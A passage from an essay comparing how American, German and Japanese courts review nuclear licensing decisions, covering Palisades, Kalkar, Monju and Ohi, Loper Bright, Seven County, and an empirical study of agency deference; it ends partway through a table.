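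By then the plant had been back in operating status for months. The groups had appealed to the commissioners in April 2025 and again on 15 July, nine days before the staff approved the restart, and waited about a year for an answer. Meanwhile, on 17 November 2025, three of them sued in a federal trial court in Michigan for a permanent injunction, as Beyond Nuclear's *Environmentalists File Federal Lawsuit Against Holtec's Unprecedented Palisades Atomic Reactor Restart* (2025) announced. They had filed two suits, and the judge dismissed one that December because nobody had paid the $405 filing fee, as Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Court Dismisses Palisades Nuclear Plant Challenge* (2025) reported.

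The court dismissed the other suit in June 2026. It held that only the courts of appeals can review an exemption tied to a licensing case, according to the Justice Department's *Court Dismisses Case Challenging Exemptions for Company to Restart Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). The court did not consider whether the exemption was lawful. In Michigan Public's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit to stop Palisades nuclear plant restart* (2026), the activist Kevin Kamps said that there was little precedent and that the groups had chosen "the route that seemed most logical to us".

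In August two organisations filed appeals in two federal courts of appeals, as ExchangeMonitor's *An environmental coalition files appeals to federal courts* (2026) reported. They may be too late to challenge the exemption, because the Hobbs Act allows 60 days to challenge a final order, and that period, counted from the exemption's approval, ended in September 2025. The commissioners refused a hearing much more recently, so that decision is probably easier to challenge.

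Workers began loading fuel at the end of that month, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026). *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported that in October one fuel assembly had tipped over and the NRC was letting Holtec retrieve it.

### The NRC as gatekeeper

What a court of appeals will review depends on how the challenger took part at the agency.

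| Challenger | What the court may review |
|---|---|
| Licence applicant, or somebody the NRC admitted as a party | The licensing decision |
| Somebody who asked for a hearing and was refused | The refusal |
| Somebody who only commented on the environmental statement for a licence | Nothing |
| Somebody who commented on a proposed general rule | Usually the rule itself |

The last row explains why Beyond Nuclear, whose challenge failed in Michigan, received a ruling on the substance of a different complaint a few weeks later. That complaint said the NRC's general environmental review for licence renewals had neglected ageing parts and climate change. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument, according to ExchangeMonitor's *D.C. Circuit rejects Beyond Nuclear challenge to NRC renewal process* (2026).

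There is a good case for making challengers go through the agency. The NRC can correct a mistake before a company has built anything, and if it does not, judges have a record to review. Kavanaugh noted that neither Texas's comments nor Fasken's request for a hearing had questioned the NRC's power to license the site, so the agency had no reason to address the argument on which it later lost in the Fifth Circuit. Requiring challengers to sue by a short deadline and in a single court also lets a company know when its licence is safe from challenge. Holtec's restart relies on a $1.5 billion federal loan, and few lenders would commit that much if any trial court could reopen the exemption years later. If the NRC refuses to admit a challenger to its proceedings, a court can overturn that refusal.

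That court's review of the refusal is weak because it tends to defer to the commissioners, who in turn give their boards "substantial deference" on whether an objection is specific enough. The judges have to consider the law when an objection is legal, but when it is technical they ask only whether the challenger offered enough detail to deserve a hearing. At Palisades, the groups say that the steam generator tubes are degraded, RTO Insider reported. A court could uphold every refusal of a hearing there without forming any view on the condition of the tubes.

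Even a legal objection can fail to get a hearing. The NRC licensed Holtec to store fuel in New Mexico under a condition that would let it take federally owned waste, which the agency conceded was illegal at the time. The NRC refused Beyond Nuclear's request for a hearing, and in August 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that the refusal was reasonable. Three states warned the Supreme Court that future host states would be unable to challenge the condition, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Urge Supreme Court to Review Nuclear Fuel Storage Case* (2025). The Court declined to hear the case in January 2026.

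The NRC admitted no outside party in the Texas case, if Gorsuch's figures are right, and its boards have rejected every petition against the Palisades restart, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Palisades steam generator appeal lodged at NRC Commission*. These refusals alone do not show whether the NRC is unfair, because it could be protecting itself or the petitions could have been badly prepared. The 19-year-old earthquake comment suggests that some of them were.

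A more promising challenge would target the contention requirement itself. The Atomic Energy Act does not mention it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 1990 partly by applying *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abandoned. Gorsuch suggested in his dissent that somebody should consider challenging the requirement. Fasken could have done so in the D.C. Circuit but did not, and the next person whom the NRC refuses to admit still could.

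## Germany and Japan: the same question under other rules

A farmer challenged a breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, less than a mile from his farm. He did not need the regulator to admit him as a party before he could sue, because German courts decide for themselves who has a right to be heard. They also normally check officials' work much more closely than American courts do. The constitution guarantees people an effective remedy against the state, and administrative judges establish the facts themselves, appointing experts where needed. German judges therefore had to justify deferring to a nuclear regulator as an exception.

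### A breeder reactor on the Rhine

The authorities issued the first partial construction permit for Kalkar on 18 December 1972. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed this only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A local court dismissed the farmer's suit. The appeal court for North Rhine-Westphalia worried about the wider consequences of an economy that ran on plutonium, and thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for breeders. It considered section 7 incompatible with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, so far as the section let officials license breeders (*Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, 1978), and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

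In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act. The judges agreed that parliament must make fundamental decisions itself, but thought it had done so by passing the Act, which covers breeder reactors. Kalkar was only a prototype, and parliament would not decide before the 1990s whether to use the technology on a large scale. The judges wrote that "only the future will show" whether breeders were useful or harmful, and that they had no legal criteria for correcting the politicians' assessment. Rehnquist had written much the same about nuclear power in *Vermont Yankee* four months earlier. But the German judges added that parliament may have a constitutional duty to reconsider its decision if new developments undermine it.

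They then compared three ways in which a statute can tie safety to technical progress. If the statute refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials need only find out what most practising engineers accept, but that lags behind new developments. A reference to the "state of the art" reduces the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. Section 7 goes further by referring to scientific knowledge. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

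The judges accepted this vague wording because they thought fixed numbers would soon be out of date and make reactors less safe, and that the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. This is a good argument for letting officials set the details instead of parliament, but it does not show that judges should defer to those officials. The Constitutional Court expected authorities and courts to fill the gap left by the wording together.

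The judges held that a licence is lawful even if nobody can rule out an accident with absolute certainty. They reasoned that experience never gives complete knowledge, and that demanding certainty would prohibit most technology. It was enough that damage was practically excluded by the standards of science and "practical reason". All citizens had to bear the remaining uncertainty as a burden of living in society. The judges gave no number for this residual risk, but they said that the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and lower still where the harm would be worse.

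"Residual risk" can mean a danger that experts understand and consider very unlikely, such as a large meteorite strike, or one that nobody has foreseen, such as the loose zirconium plate in the Detroit reactor. The judges' argument about the limits of knowledge fits unforeseen dangers best, but nobody can say how unlikely those are. Lawyers tried to resolve this by drawing further distinctions, but Marburger (1981) complained of a deplorable variety of terms and doubted that they had made anything clearer.

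According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985. By then the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to abandon nuclear power, and the reactor never received an operating licence. The project ended in March 1991.

### Wyhl: who weighs scientific disagreement?

In March 1977 a court in Freiburg cancelled the permit for a reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, because the design had no shell to contain a burst pressure vessel. The same month, a court in Würzburg considering a different plant found such a shell unnecessary. An appeal court heard extensive expert evidence about Wyhl and restored the permit in 1982. German judges had studied the engineering, as Leventhal recommended, and reached opposite conclusions.

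The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) upheld the permit on 19 December 1985 and ended this kind of review. Its central holding was that the law makes the executive responsible for weighing scientific disputes and estimating risk on that basis, and that courts may not substitute their own assessment. IPPNW, a physicians' group opposed to nuclear power, reproduces the holding in its papers for a lawsuit over the Biblis plant.

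The judges attached demanding conditions. The authorities have to consider every scientifically tenable view, including minority views. They must take precautions against harms that scientists merely suspect, and make assumptions cautious enough to allow for gaps in knowledge. Courts check whether they have done this. Under these conditions, the AEC would have had to address the doubts of its more skeptical advisers before it permitted the Detroit reactor. *Licensing procedure by steps, indemnity precaution, control by administrative courts* (1986) predicted that the judgment would influence other fields of law.

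O'Connor's frontiers-of-science deference rested mainly on the NRC's expertise, whereas the German judges relied on the responsibility that the Atomic Energy Act gives the executive. The difference matters when an agency has not investigated a risk. Its expertise may still make it seem more trustworthy than a judge, but it has not done the job the statute gave it.

A neighbour of the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, on the Elbe, feared that terrorists would attack its store for spent fuel. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008) set aside a ruling against him and sent the case back, holding that neighbours may ask a court to check the protection against such attacks. In June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the state's highest administrative court, cancelled the store's permit because the federal authority had not adequately investigated the deliberate crash of an Airbus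 A380 or the use of modern anti-tank weapons. The judges did not find the store unsafe. The ruling became final in 2015, but the fuel stayed where it was under an order from the state's regulator.

### Ikata: the government must explain first

Residents near the Ikata plant, on the Japanese island of Shikoku, made the broader argument that the constitution entitled them to take part in licensing, to see the application and the safety reviewers' papers, and to have numerical safety criteria fixed by law. In the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning how to examine and make a determination on a dispute* (1992), five justices unanimously rejected all three demands. Like the German judges, they thought detailed criteria in a statute would fall behind the science. They also thought it was enough that the prime minister had to hear and respect the opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission,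 an expert body.

The justices then said that courts reviewing a reactor permit should examine the experts' work, not decide for themselves whether the reactor is safe. Judges look for unreasonable aspects in the safety criteria the experts used, and for "errors or omissions that cannot be overlooked" in the experts' finding that the plant met those criteria. If they find either, and the government relied on the flawed criteria or finding, the permit is illegal.

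Judges must apply this test "in light of the current science and technology standards", so a permit that looked sound when the government issued it can become illegal as knowledge improves. The justices gave no separate reason for this choice, but it fits the purpose they found in the statute, which was to ensure that no serious accident would happen "by any chance", because a flaw endangers neighbours equally whether scientists discover it before or after the government grants the permit.

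In principle, the residents have to prove that the government's assessment was unreasonable. But the government holds all the papers from the safety review, so the justices required it to first show, with evidence, that its criteria and reasoning were sound. If it fails, judges presume that the assessment was unreasonable. Residents who had no right to see the papers during licensing could therefore at least make the government defend its decision in court.

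The residents of Ikata still lost. The justices accepted a lower court's finding that the accident at Three Mile Island did not undermine the safety review. They also held that a permit to install a reactor covers only its basic design, so the review did not have to consider waste disposal, reprocessing, the transport of spent fuel or the heat of waste water. American courts spent decades hearing cases on several of these subjects under NEPA.

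### Monju: a leak after the permit

The limit to basic design decided the case of Monju, another prototype breeder reactor, in Fukui Prefecture. The government approved it in 1983, and nearby residents sued two years later. It took them seven years to establish standing. According to *Isobe v. Prime Minister*, a case note in the *Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law*, a district court denied standing to all of them, an appeal court granted it to those within 20 kilometres, and the Supreme Court granted it to everyone in 1992. Courts have since become more generous, and the Nagoya District Court (2025) let people up to 170 kilometres from the Takahama plant challenge its permits, about twice the distance at which the NRC presumes standing.

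On 8 December 1995, sodium leaked from Monju's cooling system. Sodium can cause a hydrogen explosion if it touches damp concrete, so the designers had covered the floor with steel plates. The investigation found that leaked sodium corroded the steel much faster than expected, which the safety reviewers had not considered. The operators hid video footage of the damage and submitted a false report (The Japan Times, *Top court rules in favor of Monju*, 2005).

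A district court dismissed the residents' case in 2000, reasoning that the shape and depth of the steel plates belonged to the detailed design. In January 2003 an appeal court reversed that decision and declared the permit invalid, the first time the Japanese government had lost such a case. The appeal court found serious faults in the safety review of sodium leaks, damaged steam generator tubes and a core meltdown. It said officials must examine more at the permit stage for an experimental breeder than for an ordinary reactor, because so few people have experience running one.

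The residents had missed the deadline for an ordinary suit to cancel the permit. A court would normally declare the permit invalid after that only if they showed that the illegality was serious and clear, meaning obvious from the start. The appeal court dropped the requirement that it be clear because the danger to life outweighed the company's interest in a settled permit. That seems right for a reactor, since errors in a technical review are rarely obvious at the time.

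In 2005 Japan's Supreme Court restored the permit. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the justices as saying that the basic design was adequate and that accidents "could be prevented by designs in subsequent stages". Nuclear Monitor (2005) published a campaign group's complaint that the court had rejected the case "on a technicality". The justices had a point legally, because a badly designed floor can be corrected and does not necessarily void the whole permit. But the Detroit reactor was unfinished when Brennan relied on later stages in 1961, whereas Monju's operators had already completed those stages and the reactor had leaked. Monju ran again briefly in 2010, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it.

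### Ohi: is an average earthquake enough?

After the Fukushima accident, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and adopted stricter standards. On 24 May 2017 the NRA approved changes to two reactors at Kansai Electric's Ohi plant, also in Fukui. Residents argued that the company had underestimated the strongest earthquake the plant had to withstand.

The company had estimated the area of a nearby fault and used a formula based on past earthquakes to calculate the seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size. The result is an average, so a fault of that area may produce a larger earthquake. The NRA's own review guide said this and required reviewers to confirm that applicants had taken the formula's variability into account. Suppose, to invent a figure, that actual moments typically range from half to twice what the formula predicts. Allowing for this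 would double the assumed moment. In the standard Japanese method, the rapid vibrations that matter most to a reactor grow with the cube root of the moment, so they would be about 26% stronger.

In December 2020 the Osaka District Court (2020) cancelled the permit because the company had used the average as it stood and the NRA had approved the application without considering whether the average needed an addition. In the court's view, the company could have added a margin, allowed for the variability in some other reasonable way, or shown that no addition was necessary. The judges found support for their interpretation in the guide's history. When officials revised the rules after Fukushima, an expert had called for larger earthquakes to be considered. The judges rejected the residents' other objections, including those to the formula itself, the tsunami estimate and the equipment for cooling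 a molten core.

The reactors could keep running because the residents had not asked for a temporary injunction (World Nuclear News, *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units*). The government appealed within two weeks. The plaintiffs' association (2020) reported that the NRA's chairman denied any error and told his staff to revise the guide. In June 2022 the NRA deleted the clause on variability.

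The Osaka High Court restored the permit on 28 May 2026. Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026) reports that Judge Masafumi Kawabata held that the clause had never required anyone to consider adding a margin to the average. He found that the company had allowed for variability by choosing cautious values for the relevant data. O'Connor reasoned similarly when she let overestimated gas releases offset a possible leak from a repository.

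The two courts disagreed more about what the NRA's guide required than about earthquakes. The district court's reading seems more natural, since the guide mentioned variability because the formula gives an average. Overestimating the fault's size deals with uncertainty about the fault, but the clause concerned how much earthquakes vary even when geologists know the size exactly. The high court's answer would still be adequate if the overestimate were large enough to cover both, but the district court's complaint was that the NRA had never checked whether it was.

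Residents can also ask a civil court to order the company to stop a reactor, but they must show that it puts them in concrete danger. They often argue that the company should have to explain itself first, as in *Ikata*. Residents near Takahama made this argument in an appeal they lost, published by Courts in Japan. The Fukui District Court (2014) ordered Kansai Electric not to run the same two Ohi reactors, but the Nagoya High Court (2018) cancelled the order. In December 2017 a high court stopped a reactor at Ikata because of volcanic risk, then let it restart the following September, The Japan Times (2018) reported. Residents near the Genkai plant tried both routes and lost both appeals on the same day in January 2026, according to Kyushu Electric Power's *Judgments Issued in the Appeal Trials of the Lawsuit Seeking an Injunction* (2026).

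### How American review differs

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the knowledge that counts | When the agency decided | When the authority granted the licence, including developments it could foresee | When the court reviews the permit |
| Who must explain | The agency, in its decision and the record behind it | The authority must show an adequate investigation; judges also inquire into the facts | The government goes first in court; if it fails, judges presume a flaw |
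| Whether the court tests the safety standard | Usually in a separate and prompt challenge to the rule | Within limits; judges check that official guidelines are cautious enough | Yes, in the same suit as the permit |

The date would have mattered most at Monju. An American court reviewing the 1983 permit would normally have ignored a discovery made in 1995. Opponents would have had to ask the NRC to change the licence, and courts seldom review a refusal. Rehnquist's objection to hindsight is a good reason not to blame officials for what they could not have known, but a weak one for keeping a dangerous reactor running. Under the Japanese approach, however, a company can never be sure that its permit is safe from challenge. German courts take a position between the two. In a case about spent fuel at the Unterweser plant, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2012) required the authorities to consider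 developments they could foresee when they granted the licence, if they had enough data for at least a rough assessment. Judges who review European decisions about AI will face the same choice of date, and discoveries will follow those decisions sooner.

The Japanese rule on explanation looks stricter than the American one, but it lets officials present their evidence and reasoning at trial, years after the decision. Under *State Farm*, an American agency can rely only on the reasons it gave at the time. However, the NRC's contention requirement may stop an American challenger before any court asks the agency to defend its safety findings.

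Japanese judges have the widest power to examine the standard itself, since an American opponent generally cannot challenge an NRC regulation in a licensing case. But Japanese judges have made little use of this power. The rulings against the government over Monju and Ohi both concerned how officials had applied the standards, and higher courts reversed both. The German courts permanently cancelled the Brunsbüttel permit, even though they are not allowed to weigh the science.

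## Loper Bright (2024) and Seven County (2025): what deference remains

Like the German judges, American judges must now find that a statute assigns a question to an agency before they let the agency settle what the law allows. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* and held that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means, including how much it leaves for an agency to decide.

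### Who reads the statute

Under *Chevron*, judges first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if they would have read it differently. The Court justified this in 1984 partly by reasoning that filling gaps in a statute requires policy choices, and that agencies answer to voters through the president.

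Loper Bright concerned a rule that made herring boats pay up to $710 a day for the government observers they carried. Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on the wording of the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and sets no deferential standard for doing so. The APA does set deferential standards for reviewing policy choices and findings of fact, namely the arbitrary-and-capricious and substantial-evidence tests. Roberts took this difference to be deliberate.

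Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that some legal questions are really scientific, such as when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a "protein" under a drug law. Roberts replied that courts had handled technical statutes before 1984 and could still consult the agency. The agency's reading cannot bind the court, but courts may give it weight if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

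Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency. One of Roberts's examples is a statute that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and directs the NRC to define that term by regulation. He also mentioned statutes that use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Atomic Energy Act's "adequate protection" looks like another such phrase. If it is, courts set the outer limits and the NRC decides what is adequate within them, so *Loper Bright* would change little about ordinary safety decisions. Judge Mikva set one such limit in 1987, when he ruled that the NRC could not consider cost in deciding what is adequate.

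*Loper Bright* may also help people whom the NRC refuses to admit to its hearings less than expected. Roberts wrote that the ruling does not call into question earlier decisions that used *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions. Those include the D.C. Circuit's 1990 decision upholding the contention requirement, so a challenger would probably do better in a circuit that has never ruled on the requirement.

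*Loper Bright* also left in place the separate doctrine that courts defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Judge Bork relied on that doctrine in the Diablo Canyon earthquake case, but the Supreme Court had already narrowed it by the time of *Loper Bright*, in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). A judge may now defer only if the regulation is still ambiguous after the judge has tried all the ordinary methods of interpretation, and only if the agency's reading is its considered position and draws on its expertise.

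### One storage site, four questions

A proposal to store spent fuel at a private site far from any reactor, like the one in Texas, raises questions of each kind.

| Question | Kind | Who decides in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May the NRC license such a site at all? | Meaning of the statutes | The court, which may give weight to the NRC's long practice |
| Will the casks leak? | Scientific prediction | The NRC, if its explanation is reasonable and the record supports it |
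| Is the remaining risk low enough? | Policy choice under a flexible standard | The NRC, within limits the court sets |
| How far must the environmental statement follow the fuel? | Scope of a NEPA study | Mostly the NRC, since *Seven County* |

The D.C. and Tenth Circuits had answered the first question in the NRC's favour and the Fifth Circuit against it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Supreme Court decides interim storage case on procedural grounds in NRC*. The Supreme Court decided *NRC v. Texas* on other grounds, but the majority did respond to the dissent on this question. One response, the law firm Pillsbury notes, was that if the Atomic Energy Act did not cover private storage, nobody would need a licence for it. A judge can assess that argument about the statute's meaning without technical knowledge of storage casks.

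The major questions doctrine makes it harder for agencies to show that Congress gave them a power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of such economic and political significance. Under this test, the EPA could lose even if it was right about the climate. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit cited the doctrine as a further reason to cancel the Texas storage licence, because the country had fought over nuclear waste for half a century. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without deciding whether the doctrine applies to nuclear waste. The doctrine poses little threat to ordinary reactor licences, because Congress clearly gave the NRC the power to issue them.

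### An 88-mile railway

Eleven months after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County*, which involved the kind of question on which agencies still get deference. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval in 2023, ruling that the study had not properly analysed the extra drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast.

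On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, all eight participating justices voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the D.C. Circuit had failed to give the board "substantial deference", and that NEPA did not require it to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) quotes his statement that judges should not "micromanage" an agency's choices about how broad and detailed to make an environmental statement if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The title comes from Kavanaugh's remark at oral argument that the 2023 amendments to NEPA called for "deference squared".

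Kavanaugh relied heavily on the nuclear cases. He cited *Baltimore Gas* for deference to "speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments", and extended that deference to an agency's decisions about which effects are significant and which alternatives are feasible. O'Connor's sentence in *Baltimore Gas* had covered only scientific predictions within the NRC's special expertise. At the end of his opinion, reprinted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Kavanaugh quoted Rehnquist's advice to the neighbours of Three Mile Island to take their policy objections to the political process, and his phrase "under the guise of judicial review" from *Vermont Yankee*.

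Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that she would first ask whether the agency's own statute lets it reject a project because of a particular harm. If it does not, the agency need not study that harm; otherwise, the court would ask whether the agency had reasonably judged the harm too remote. She resolved the case at the first step, because a railway has to carry whatever lawful freight customers bring, and the board could not reject this one on the ground that it would carry oil.

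The difference could matter for nuclear power. Table S-3 covers uranium mines, reprocessing plants and a repository, all far from the reactor and many built by somebody else. The NRC could now argue that these are separate projects, though no court has decided the point. It would have a fair case on mines, but its case on waste looks weak, because a reactor makes its own spent fuel and Kavanaugh said that agencies may still have to study a project's own distant effects, such as smoke that drifts downwind. The argument about waste would fail more easily under Sotomayor's test, since the NRC has the authority to refuse a licence on environmental grounds.

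### Did the Court change the law?

Schiff and Yates's article *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* defends the Supreme Court's decision in that case as a correction. It argues that lower courts had turned NEPA's modest duty to study and disclose into something much larger, while the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The nuclear cases support this argument. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRC over energy conservation at Midland, public fear at Three Mile Island and possible leaks from a nuclear waste repository, and the Supreme Court reversed it each time.

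Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the majority went "beyond precedent" by requiring substantial deference on nearly every decision under NEPA, even though many of these decisions mix law with fact. It also disputes that there was much to correct, since agencies were already winning most of these cases. It cites a study that found challengers took only about one in 450 NEPA decisions to court between 2001 and 2013. That low rate is weaker evidence if the few decisions that reach court concern the largest projects. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, similarly objects that sweeping deference had suddenly become a "bedrock principle."

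The critics seem right about scope. Rehnquist decided for himself in 1983 which harms were too remote for NEPA, whereas Kavanaugh leaves much of that decision to the agency. The defenders have the better argument about scientific predictions, because *Baltimore Gas* already required courts to defer to agencies on those. Kranz and Perls add that the Court did not overrule its earlier cases requiring a "hard look" and a "searching and careful" review.

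Roberts's opinion in *Loper Bright* rejected deference on questions of law, but the APA does call for deference on other questions. *Seven County* illustrates the division. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County*, judges decide what NEPA means by a "detailed" statement, and the agency decides which details to include. Some commentators still see a conflict between the two decisions. Balls and Strikes, a website critical of the current Court, points out that the justices found no deferential standard in the APA in 2024 and made deference the central principle a year later. Bendisz (2026), in *Administrative Law's Neoclassical Turn in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, asks whether the Court is adopting a "neoclassical" theory, which tries to reconcile the supremacy of Congress with the rule of law in a government run largely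 by agencies.

The division is less clear when someone must decide what counts as a legal question. Kranz and Perls read the majority as treating an agency's authority over a separate project as a question of law, and where one project ends and another begins as a question of fact. Columbia Law School finds a passage in which the majority seems to defer to agencies even on the extent of their own authority, which is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*.

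*Seven County* also concerns only NEPA. A challenge to the NRC's finding that a plant is safe arises under the Atomic Energy Act, and courts apply the ordinary APA tests to it, with whatever deference *Baltimore Gas* adds on scientific questions.

### A flawed study and a valid licence

Kavanaugh added that a court need not vacate an approval just because the environmental study was deficient, at least without some reason to think a better study might have led the agency to refuse. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, suggests that this may mean courts should disregard harmless errors, or that it may endorse remand without vacatur, which the Supreme Court had never ruled on. Vacatur remains the "ordinary" remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), particularly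 when an agency did no study at all.

In nuclear cases this could matter more than the extra deference. The NRC wrote the studies that courts demanded on severe accidents at Limerick and on attacks at Diablo Canyon, and neither study changed its decision. A judge who asks whether a better study would have led the NRC to refuse a licence will usually have to answer no, so the more fixed an agency's views are, the less likely a court is to overturn its approvals. Under Kavanaugh's suggestion, the court in 2012 might have left the NRC's findings on spent fuel in force while the agency did the further analysis. That would have spared companies a two-year halt in licensing but given the NRC less reason to hurry.

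### Ageing reactors

Eight days after the *Seven County* decision, the NRC told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling applied "squarely" to Beyond Nuclear's challenge to the agency's general environmental review for licence renewals. In a letter published by the NRC, the challengers replied that *Seven County* was "inapposite" because it concerned the effects of activities separate from the railway itself.

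The dispute was over the NRC's finding that severe accidents had a "small" environmental impact at every plant. The NRC had multiplied the harm from a core melt by the probability that one would happen, as Judge Sentelle had wanted in 2012. Its new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits it had set in 1996. At oral argument about ageing parts and the storms and floods of a changing climate, Judge Patricia Millett asked how an assessment could be reasonable "if it's not looking at the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025).

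Millett nevertheless joined the unanimous ruling for the NRC on 21 July 2026. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) reasoned that ageing and climate change are inputs to the estimate of an environmental impact, not impacts themselves. The NRC had studied that impact at length, so he concluded that *Seven County* gave it room to choose how deeply to examine the inputs. He also found that the NRC had a wide margin for error, which the challengers did not dispute. The NRC had predicted that other factors might raise the risk four or five times. Even a fivefold increase would only reduce the margin from a factor of 120 to 24, so ageing would have to multiply the risk by 24 to use up the rest.

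The weakest part of the NRC's analysis was its assumption that components fail at a constant rate however old they are. The NRC argued that its inspection and maintenance programmes are designed to keep the rate constant, but in 2014 its own staff had documented gaps in their knowledge of ageing. In 2012 Sentelle had refused to accept a compliance programme as proof that storage pools would not leak. Garcia distinguished that case because the NRC had offered the programme in place of an analysis, whereas here it used its programmes to support one. He noted that years of further research had followed the 2014 documents, and that the challengers had given no concrete reason to think the programmes were failing.

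The distinction is sound, but the margin is what makes the ruling convincing. Unlike O'Connor in 1983, the judges had a figure for how much error the estimate could tolerate. That figure is an average, though, so some plants probably have less margin than others, and the oldest reactors may not have any to spare. The NRC also described the fall in its estimates as a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent". Nothing can decrease by more than 100%, and a number that becomes 120 times smaller has fallen by about 99%. The D.C. Circuit quoted the phrase without comment, although a judge could catch the mistake without knowing any physics. The mistake did not affect the result.

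*Seven County* probably did not decide the case. The NRC had won on a similar record in 2016, and Garcia still applied *State Farm*'s requirement that an agency consider every important aspect of a problem. The D.C. Circuit had first interpreted *Seven County* in August 2025, when it "embraced" the new standard, according to Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit Embraces High Court’s NEPA Precedent, Curbing Challenges* (2025). Industry lawyers expected fewer suits in that court as a result.

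### A technical rule stopped for want of an answer

The day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court showed in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) how demanding the arbitrary-and-capricious test can still be. The case concerned a federal plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines. The EPA had chosen pollution controls for 23 states together, by comparing their cost with how much they would clean the air. Courts then blocked the EPA from applying the plan to 12 of those states, which produced more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

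People commenting on the draft had asked whether the same controls would make sense if some states dropped out. Justice Gorsuch, writing for five justices, found that the EPA had probably given no reasoned reply, and the Court paused the plan before the D.C. Circuit had ruled on its legality. He did not say that the controls were wrong for the remaining states. Justice Barrett, dissenting with three others, thought the comments had barely raised the issue. She also thought the EPA's method probably did not depend on how many states took part, because it was based on the cost of controls at each type of plant.

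Barrett's reading of the method is plausible, and if she was right, the Court stopped a sound rule because the EPA had not explained something its engineers took for granted. An agency that relies on *Baltimore Gas* therefore still has to answer difficult public comments. The case also gave some support to Bazelon's low opinion of judges' technical literacy. Gorsuch's opinion, as first released, referred five times to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) when it meant nitrogen oxides, an error the Court later corrected.

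The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025) lists *Ohio* under hard-look review, next to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), which the Food and Drug Administration won. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids argued that the agency had changed its position on what scientific evidence they needed to show that their products would benefit public health. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside because the agency's decisions were consistent enough with its earlier guidance, in which it had never promised that weaker studies would suffice.

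## Do courts defer in practice, and should they?

*Chevron* may have made little difference to who won in court, though lawyers argued about it for forty years. Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities* (2026), started from about 491,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875. He used language models, trained partly on cases that law students had labelled by hand, to find roughly 28,000 in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute, and to classify whether the court accepted it. Agencies won 58% of those cases in the appeals courts and 50% in the Supreme Court.

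Stiglitz then compared results before and after 1984, using periods of five to forty years on each side and, in some versions, allowing for changes in the judges and agencies. For the appeals courts, he could rule out an effect as large as five percentage points in all but one of his estimates. Five points is about the difference a litigant could expect from moving a case between two randomly chosen circuits. The Supreme Court results are less clear, partly because the justices choose which cases to hear.

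Agencies won more often in three earlier counts that Stiglitz discusses, by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, and by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer.

| Count | Decisions | Share the agency won |
|---|---|---|
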